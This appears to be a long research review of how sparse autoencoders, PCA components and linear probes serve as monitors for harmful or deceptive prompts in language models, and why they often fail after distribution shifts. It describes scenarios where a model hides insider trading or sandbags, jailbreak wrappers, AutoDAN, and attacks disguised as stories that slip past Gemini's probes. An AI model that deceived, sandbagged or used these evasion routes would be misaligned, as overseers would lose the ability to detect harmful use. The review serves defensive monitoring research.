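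Researchers call the part of an activation that an SAE discards "dark matter", although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that papers use the name for several different quantities. Some of the discarded part is structure that a short list of dictionary entries can't represent, and some is lost because training failed to capture it. On Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that general-purpose SAEs left out patterns that a dictionary could have represented, and that SAEs trained only on clinical text left out less.

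Compression can lose a large share of the variance in activations with little effect on ordinary text prediction. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) tested SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on text like their training data. With about 69 active entries per token, the SAEs explained 77.6% of the variance. When the model ran on the reconstructions, it kept 98.3% of its predictive performance by a standard measure. A monitor may still need something in the unexplained 22.4%, because a signal can be important for detecting one kind of request but barely help predict the next word.

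Reconstruction may also get worse on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAEs to adjust an image classifier's activations. SAEs trained on each dataset's own images improved accuracy on all six datasets. A general SAE reconstructed some datasets poorly, including one of aircraft images, and could seriously reduce accuracy on them.

### The harmful-intent study

The best-known test of SAEs as monitors is *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. They reasoned that a probe can learn noise, spurious correlations or true signal. Noise matters little with enough training data, so a probe's performance after a shift depends on whether it relies on the true signal or the spurious correlations. If an SAE had clean entries for concepts such as danger or violence, a probe limited to a few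 entries should rely on those concepts and transfer better.

The test used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to tell prompts with harmful intent from harmless ones, whether or not the model would refuse them. The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850 from other collections. Some harmful requests came wrapped in text meant to get past a model's refusals, and some harmful-sounding text came with an instruction that made the request harmless. The wrappers and instructions differed between the training and out-of-distribution sets.

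The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Probes on a single SAE entry could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 entries did almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts but distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of the predicted result. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

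Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. The table shows how much lower its AUROC was than the plain probe's:

| SAE | Training prompts | Ordinary test prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The probe on the reconstruction gives the study's most direct evidence about the discarded component, because the activations it receives differ from the plain probe's only in lacking that component. It has as many inputs as the plain probe and learns from the same prompts and labels. A probe on 20 entries differs from the plain probe in its number of weights, how the researchers chose its inputs and what those inputs mean, and any of these could explain its failure.

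For the general-purpose SAE, that component contributed about 27 times as much after the shift as before it. An engineer who checked only held-out prompts from the training distribution would have concluded that the SAE discarded nothing useful, much like the engineer who drops a minor direction in the regression example.

Even so, the drop of 0.048 is small. The AUROC falls from 0.999 to about 0.951, which is still good by the standards of tests in this field. Out of 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the detector ranks about 49 in the wrong order instead of one.

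The drop could matter more for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 catches about 98% of harmful ones, while one with 0.951 catches about 51%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so this only shows how a small drop in AUROC can come with a large drop in detections.

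The test also doesn't show how the discarded component helped. The reconstruction may have lacked the signal needed for the new prompts, or it may have kept that signal but made a less reliable pattern easier to learn from the training prompts. Fitting a new probe to reconstructions of labelled out-of-distribution prompts would distinguish these cases, as it did for the bird photographs in Uselis and Oh's study.

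### How robust are plain probes?

SAEs helped the plain probe reach 0.999. When Smith and colleagues looked for the SAE entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed formatting differences like this before the final comparison, which helped every probe. Without the cleaning, the plain probe would presumably have learned these differences and transferred less well.

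Plain probes have done much worse in other tests on harmful prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also didn't carry over to another.

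Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained detectors of malicious prompts on 16 datasets and tested them on a 17th, leaving out each dataset in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, a plain probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from all the datasets. On left-out datasets it was 0.912, compared with 0.838 for an SAE probe. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe did better, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3% for the plain one. Which method transfers better therefore depends on the model, or perhaps on the quality of its SAE.

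Fomin also checked whether using SAE entries stops a probe from learning dataset quirks. Among the 50 entries with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma were shortcuts, meaning that their weight fell by at least half or changed sign when one dataset was left out of training. These shares depend on the cutoff, ranging from 14% to 56% for Llama. At any of these cutoffs, a probe built on SAE entries can still rely heavily on where a prompt came from.

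Removing dataset-specific directions from the plain activations did not work either. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's dataset, average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. The effect on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the dataset directions also removes part of the attack signal.

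### Many datasets and harder conditions

SAEs might do badly on a single task by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 entries whose average scores differed most between the two answers.

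Kantamneni and colleagues imagined an engineer who chooses a method for each task using validation data, since choosing on test data would favour whichever side had more variants. They measured the chosen methods' test scores with five ordinary methods available, and again with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score.

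The researchers then made the tasks harder, because a restricted probe should help most when a plain one has trouble learning. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, or flipped up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions.

The covariate shift experiments used eight tasks with altered test prompts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Plain probes generally did better. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". The best SAE entry had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it was tied to the English words and did not respond to the French phrase at all.

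The results depend on how strong the competing method is. SAE probes beat plain ones on only 2.2% of the datasets when both used the last token of each prompt. When the SAE probes could use each entry's highest score over the whole prompt, they won 19.6% of the time on a sample of 60 datasets, but this fell to 8.7% once the plain methods included a probe that could also use every token. An SAE entry also revealed a flaw in one dataset, where AI-written text usually ended in a full stop and human text often ended in a space, but the researchers later found the same flaw with a plain probe. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says that SAEs still made such flaws considerably easier to find.

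Another weakness of picking entries by their score on training data is that, with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance. There is little reason to expect a chance match to survive a distribution shift. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with key parts left random and untrained did about as well as trained ones when researchers probed with the best-matching entry.

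Discarding directions does not always hurt, though. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) removed the low-variance directions from a model's activations before training any SAE. On two probing benchmarks, probes on the remaining 768 to 1,792 directions did at least as well as probes on the full activations. This result does not establish whether the discarded directions would have mattered after a shift like the one in the DeepMind study.

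### Mixed transfer

In some tests, neither SAE entries nor plain probes are reliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that Gemma 2 can tell whether a question is answerable. The team chose SAE entries using 2,000 questions about short passages, then tested them on other material, such as equations with a missing variable. On questions about passages, the best entries reached about 80% accuracy and plain probes about 90%. On new material, some entries matched the plain probe and others failed. On questions about celebrities, the plain probe did badly while a few SAE entries did well.

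The SAE often had an entry that worked on the new questions, but that entry did not stand out on the original ones. Combining several entries improved accuracy on familiar questions but did not beat the best single entry on new ones. The usual way of choosing entries can therefore miss a useful concept that is in the dictionary.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, reports better results for SAEs on familiar data. With enough labelled examples, probes on a GPT-4o SAE with about 512,000 entries usually beat plain probes at tasks such as detecting harassment and violence. The researchers then tested harassment and violence detection under two shifts, one between languages and one between conversations and other text. At a given accuracy on familiar data, the SAE probes transferred worse than plain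 ones in two of the four cases. A plain probe did as well or better in all four if the researchers first asked the model whether the passage contained the content in question.

A possible reason for the failures is that an SAE's encoder learns which concepts usually occur together. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained SAEs on synthetic data in which some concepts never appeared together, and the SAEs failed when tested on the missing combinations. A slower method that searches for the best combination of dictionary entries separately for each input succeeded almost perfectly when given the true dictionary.

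Two versions of this paper differ on which part of the SAE to fix. In the preprint, the slower search did not close the gap when it used the SAE's learned dictionary, so the dictionary was the problem. In the published abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that the slower search substantially improved results even with an SAE's dictionary, which points more to the encoder. Either way, the failures may reflect current SAEs more than sparse summaries in general. Plain probes also have a limit in this theory. If a model stores a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a linear method needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover them and a suitable non-linear method needs about 920, while typical models have a few thousand.

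### A deployment where SAE probes did better

The strongest published case for SAE probes is *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), Goodfire's report on its own product. It describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire trained the detector on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' private data, so it had to transfer to real messages in English and Japanese.

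SAE probes on Llama-3.1-8B lost less accuracy than any other probes when moving from synthetic to real messages, including probes that combined information from many tokens. They also did better with mislabelled training data and Japanese text, but not on English alone. A smaller language model trained specifically for the task matched them at finding the exact text of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

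Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from those of earlier studies. The shift was probably larger, the task was to label single tokens instead of whole prompts, and the SAE had only 8 entries per dimension, while most earlier ones had 32. A smaller dictionary may split a concept into fewer narrow entries. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the test because Rakuten's messages are private. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so its success does not show that a weighted sum of a few clean concepts transfers well.

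### Steering with and without the discarded component

The discarded component can also matter when engineers try to change a model's behaviour. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, wanted a single control for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They collected activations from 200 pairs of prompts, in which the same final answer was either the user's wrong suggestion or the model's own choice, then ran PCA on the differences and kept the top 100 or 150 directions.

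The method multiplies the part of each activation inside this PCA subspace by β² and the discarded component by β. Chen and colleagues tested three models on three datasets and measured how consistently honest answers became more common as β rose, on a scale from −1 to 1. The full method scored 0.92, the PCA part alone scored −0.21, and the discarded component alone scored 0.18.

Chen and colleagues call both parts essential. They suggest that the PCA directions mix sycophancy with noise, since some of them point towards fragments of computer code, and that the discarded component compensates. But at β = 1.8, the PCA-only version of Llama gave almost no answers that counted as either honest or sycophantic on two datasets. This shows that the model needs the discarded component to function, but not that the component contains a sycophancy signal. The PCA part did fairly well at detection.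 The share of an activation inside the subspace separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.94, although the researchers chose the layer and number of directions to maximise this score.

### What the failures say about SAEs

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for their result:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe.
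- The SAE may have learned the right concepts, but not cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack directions that make up part of the true signal.
- The dictionary may represent spurious patterns as well as it represents the true signal, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the latter.

They suspect a mixture of causes. Better SAEs could fix concepts that are unclean or missing, but not ones that are inherently complicated. The loss from the reconstruction is most consistent with missing directions, while Fomin's shortcut entries are consistent with the idea that SAEs also represent spurious patterns.

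Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the sparse probes do not test SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not expect a probe on a few of those concepts to transfer much better than a plain probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of reasonable concepts, a question that is not specific to SAEs or even to neural networks. A commenter on the summary by Kantamneni's team noted that all the probes there used one layer. The commenter argued that if the model does not represent the relevant concept directly at that layer, a plain probe can combine many weak clues while a sparse probe cannot.

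The objection is a good reason not to blame SAEs for the failure of the 20-entry probes, but it does not apply to the probe on the reconstruction, which was not limited to a few concepts. If the SAE had reconstructed the activations perfectly, that probe would have done exactly as well as the plain one, so the 0.048 gap measures a defect of the SAE.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied to Marks that this study was only part of why the team decided to put less work into SAEs. Other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, and most successes seemed narrow or contrived. The researcher would have accepted SAE probes that did slightly worse than plain ones, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

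Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the entries, for example by removing the ones that look spurious. Two of the studies did something close to this and found small gains. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight entries by relevance for each of three tasks. Keeping only the top-ranked entry raised the AUROC on shifted prompts by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, which was little of the AUROC lost to the shift. Fomin set the shortcut entries to zero, which raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points on Gemma but left it almost unchanged on Llama, where the remaining entries held much the same information as the removed ones.

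## Can the directions that transfer be picked out before deployment?

An engineer who has labels for even a few deployment examples can often find directions that still work in deployment. Without labels, the task is much harder. In a test on deception probes, a language model chose components by reading descriptions of them. Its choices recovered most of the performance lost to the shift on one dataset but only a quarter on another. The main alternative is to train the probe on more varied data, so that the directions are found during training.

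### With a handful of deployment labels

Suppose a hospital has thousands of labelled scans from its old imaging software and only a few from the new version. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Project and Probe*, propose a method for this situation called Pro². It keeps a pretrained network fixed and works in two steps:

1. Using the training data, find the direction in the representation that best predicts the label. Then find the best predictor at right angles to it, and continue until there are d directions.
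2. Project the few deployment examples onto these d directions and fit a linear classifier to the resulting d numbers.

Pro² ranks directions by how well they predict the training labels, whereas PCA would rank them by variance. Each new direction has to predict the label without using the earlier ones, so later directions hold evidence that an ordinary classifier might ignore. If the first direction on Waterbirds mostly reflects the background, a later one may have to reflect the bird. The deployment labels then show which direction to weight more heavily. The OrthoP method of Morwani and colleagues also looks for evidence outside the directions a model relies on most, but it averages two models and uses no deployment data.

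How many directions should the engineer keep? Let w be the weights of the best linear classifier for deployment, and let M be the number of labelled deployment examples. Chen and colleagues prove that the extra error compared with that classifier is at most roughly

length of the part of w outside the d directions + √(d/M)

The first term is the bias, the error from dropping directions needed at deployment. The second is the variance, the error from estimating d weights from M examples. A shift affects only the bias. With no shift, the first direction points the same way as w, so one direction is enough.

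Suppose the representation has four directions and w has length 1. Under a mild shift, the weights of w along the ranked directions are (0.98, 0.14, 0.1, 0.1). Under a severe shift, they are (0.1, 0.1, 0.14, 0.98). With all constants set to 1, the two terms add up as follows:

| Shift | Directions kept | Bias | Sum with 4 examples | Sum with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
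| Mild | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Severe | 1 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| Severe | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Keeping one direction helps only when the shift is mild and labels are scarce. This resembles the keep-or-drop rule for regression, except that the relevant examples come from deployment.

Experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA showed the same pattern. One direction was best when the test images had the same spurious correlation as the training images, but the classifier needed more directions and more labels when the test images came from the minority groups that break this correlation.

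Chen and colleagues report gains of 5–15% over earlier methods, such as a linear probe on the full representation, across four datasets with few deployment labels. The gains were smaller on two harder datasets with many classes, Living17 (animal photographs) and FMoW (satellite images). With one labelled image per class, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.2% on Living17 and from 17.5% to 20.2% on FMoW. With five images per class, the gain on Living17 was 0.4 points.

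The method also needs more labels than it first appears to, because the researchers chose d and other settings using a separate set of labelled deployment examples. A hospital with four labelled scans would have no such set. The researchers leave choosing directions without any deployment labels to future work.

### Choosing components for a deception probe

Yoo and Skapars studied that problem with the probes on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier. Their training data came from role-played scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. Removing ambiguous replies left 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones. They tested the probes on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this, and someone asks it to confirm that it did nothing wrong. In Sandbagging,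 it is told to underperform on some tasks.

The probe on the full representation had AUROCs of 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each test dataset, using only the top 100 components of the role-play data, had AUROCs between 0.869 and 0.950. Those components therefore contained the information needed, but the role-play probe gave it the wrong weights.

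They then searched for a better subset of the 100 components. Starting from none, the search repeatedly added the component that most improved the AUROC on the test dataset and stopped when no addition helped by more than 0.001. At every step, the probe learned its weights from role-play data alone. The search settled on an average of 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. The table gives the AUROCs on the two harder datasets:

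| Probe trained on role-play data | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The middle row is an upper bound on what an engineer could expect, because Yoo and Skapars used test labels to choose the probe's components. They chose the components on four fifths of each test dataset and scored them on the remaining fifth, so the search could not just fit individual examples. But both parts share the same topics and wording, so it could still pick components that work on one dataset and fail on the next. The bound is also only a practical one, because the search adds one component at a time and tries fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 186 billion ways to choose 8 components out of 100, so it could miss a better set.

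Simple rules did not find the same components as the search. Taking the same number of top-variance components matched the search only on Confirm, the easy case. Ranking components by how heavily the role-play probe relied on them did no better than using the full representation. Even ranking them by how heavily a probe trained on labeled test data relied on them scored below chance on Sandbagging, though it worked well on Report. A likely reason is that a component can separate honest from deceptive replies in both the role-play and test data but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on role-play pushes the test scores the wrong way.

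Most of the directions that transferred explained relatively little variance, so a PCA summary limited to the top 20 components would have discarded them. Of the components that the search chose, only 3 of 13 were among the top 20 by variance for Report, none of 7 for Confirm and 2 of 15 for Sandbagging. By contrast, 11 of the 15 components that the role-play probe relied on most were in the top 20.

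To choose components without test data, the researchers gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, the eight role-play examples with the highest values along each component and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed, then rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so the researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. Component 62, which contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, scored 6. Component 9, which contrasts talk of medical leave with project updates, scored 3, although the search had chosen it for two of the three test datasets.

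The 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search on Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. On both, they did much better than the 19 components with the highest variance. On Confirm, nearly every method did about equally well.

The language model had no access to test data, but its instructions specified deception as the target and low scores for components that reflect surface wording. These instructions and the model's existing knowledge about lying supplied the advance knowledge of deployment that Ruan and colleagues proved every method needs.

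The evidence covers one language model, one layer and one training dataset. The researchers used layer 15 because an earlier study had found that probes transferred best there. An engineer facing a new kind of deception would not know which layer was best. The researchers did not test whether the model uses the chosen components. Even the best label-free result on Sandbagging, 0.662, is too low for a useful monitor.

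### Fewer directions or more varied data?

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied the same kind of failure in Google's Gemma 3 models, at four sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In his main dataset, the model answers 1,000 factual questions twice, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. Full probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size. Probes on the top principal components needed several of them to come close:

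| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

The first row shows only that the direction of greatest variance is a poor deception detector. Kumar treats it as evidence that deception is not a single direction, but every linear probe scores inputs along one direction, given by its weights, and the full probes did almost perfectly. All these scores come from held-out questions in the same dataset, so they do not show how many directions a probe needs to transfer.

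The transfer tests are better evidence against one universal direction. Kumar added a dataset of role-played deception and one in which the model's answer contradicts its own apparent belief, then tested each probe on the two datasets it wasn't trained on. Of the 24 tests across four model sizes, three had an AUROC above 0.8 and 11 were below 0.5. On the 27B model, a probe trained on false answers scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. Reversing its output would have given 0.853, so the probe distinguished the two kinds of reply, but with the sign reversed.

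Choosing a different layer did not fix this. When Kumar retrained each probe at the layer that suited the test dataset, average AUROC on the 27B model fell slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574. The 0.602 figure doesn't match his main transfer results, which average about 0.42 for that model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

He then told the models to answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a five-year-old and a robot, and the average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and 0.485 on the 27B model. He suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface cues that the probe had learned. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. He concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data.

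That conclusion is only partly supported, because the 27B probe with added styles also used a different layer (34 instead of 27). At layer 34, the probe trained without any styles averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles. The change of layer therefore accounts for most of the recovery from 0.485, and the varied training data for the last 0.062. That last gain is still useful because it reduces wrongly ordered pairs from about 79 to 17 in 1,000.

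It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive replies, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these replies just as highly as the real lies, so they may be detecting the instruction to deceive. A probe that recognises such instructions in any style could still miss a model that lies without being told to.

Component selection and varied data both change which directions a probe relies on. With selection, a person or a language model has to judge which patterns will last. With varied data, training gives less weight to any pattern that fails in one of the training styles, but it can only rule out patterns that fail somewhere in the collection. Kumar's probe, trained on four writing styles, also worked on four others, much as the model of Kwon and colleagues handled every task inside the larger space that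 its training tasks covered. Kumar did not test whether training on varied styles also helped the probe detect another kind of deception.

### Does harmfulness occupy a compact subspace?

If harmful requests always fell along the same few directions, an engineer could find those directions once and monitor them everywhere. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in Llama-3.1-8B by training a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons. They used ten harmful prompts per kind and ten harmless ones for comparison. They arranged the 55 weight vectors in a matrix and counted the components needed to account for 95% of its sum of squares. In every layer but one, a single component was enough, so the 55 probes pointed in nearly the same direction.

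Although the probes agree, more than one direction carries the information. When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes averaged about 87% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the original probes. The Waterbirds network that Morwani and colleagues studied also did not use all the predictive information available to it.

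The harmless prompts may also explain the agreement, since they all came from one collection of everyday instructions, and any quirk of that collection would push all 55 probes the same way. On harmful prompts from another source and school-level maths problems, the combined probes averaged 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Subtracting the shared direction from the model's activations cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for getting past a model's refusals, from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without the subtraction.

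Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the main directions of activations from maths problems and two sets of harmful prompts. Their measure of overlap is 0 if two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. If harmful prompts had their own subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with the maths problems, but in some models they overlapped less.

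The two studies measure different things, so both results can be right. Suppose two groups of prompts vary widely along the same horizontal axis, but the harmful ones sit slightly higher than the harmless ones. Both groups have the same main direction, so their overlap is 1, yet a probe along the vertical axis separates them perfectly. Overlap between main directions therefore cannot rule out a minor direction that identifies harm, so it does not establish Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety is not linearly separable in language models.

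Elsewhere, the paper makes a narrower claim. It accepts that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model on particular prompts, but rejects the assumption that these directions form a stable subspace that belongs only to safety and survives further training. A monitor that has to keep working as its model changes needs something close to that assumption to be true.

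### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Engineers can also use directions to control what a model learns. Yoo and Skapars describe a method from Casademunt and colleagues (2025) that uses automated descriptions to identify unwanted concepts inside a model and removes them during fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned behaviour. In the cow example, removing the grass direction throughout training would lead the network to learn the animal's shape instead. If the direction were removed only after training, a network that had relied on grass might not have learned any other way to recognise cows.

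This works only if the unwanted concept has directions that the wanted behaviour does not need. Ponkshe and colleagues tested a version of this idea on five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They subtracted each original model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and treated the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on maths problems or harmful conversations and kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace.

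The subspace strengthened both kinds of learning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave a maths accuracy of 53%, compared with 50% for a random subspace of the same size. After harmful training, the subspace gave a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.65 for the random one. The researchers also trained models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Both harmfulness and maths accuracy fell. They did not test directions chosen by reading descriptions, so their result does not contradict that of Casademunt and colleagues.

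Removing a direction can also change behaviour the engineer did not mean to change. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues studied this in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026). For each of five categories of refusal, such as copyright or deceptive requests, they found the two main directions that distinguish prompts the model refuses from matched ones it accepts. They removed one category's directions and measured how strongly the model still preferred refusing in the others.

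Removing the directions for one category often affected other categories as much as the intended one. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the directions for deceptive requests changed refusals broadly, while removing those for harmful requests had a more local effect. Overlap between two subspaces did not by itself predict the size of an effect. The largest effects tended to occur when the subspaces overlapped and the removed one also lay close to the directions that track whether the model finally refuses or complies. An engineer could measure both the overlap and this closeness before removing anything.

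### Probes in production

Google uses probes in the public version of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The shift in prompt length did the most damage. The team trained on short prompts because long ones took too much compute, but real prompts can contain up to about a million tokens. The table gives error rates in percent. For the last column, another Gemini model rewrote the attacks as stories.

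| Detector | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
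| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

The first two rows use the same kind of probe, trained the same way, and differ only in how they combine token scores. Averaging dilutes the signal, since 100 harmful tokens in a 900,000-token prompt get only one part in 9,000 of the weight. Taking the highest running average fixes this, but a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident, so false alarms rise. The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and reports the highest result, which kept both missed harmful prompts and false alarms low. For this shift, the probe's direction was mostly adequate, and choosing better components would not have fixed the failure.

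Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much. On this shift, then, a better way of combining tokens could replace broader training data. It helped little against attacks disguised as stories, which the sliding-window probe missed 42.5% of the time. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data, and that neither has solved deliberate evasion.

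A probe that takes little compute can also pass its uncertain cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. This helps when a shift makes the probe's predictions uncertain, but not when it makes them confidently wrong, because those prompts never reach the language model.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, which came from a different distribution than the test data. Compared with a typical version, this lowered test error by a median of only 0.003. The best of the 100 versions on the test data was often much better than the one they kept, so selecting on validation data missed probes that transferred better.
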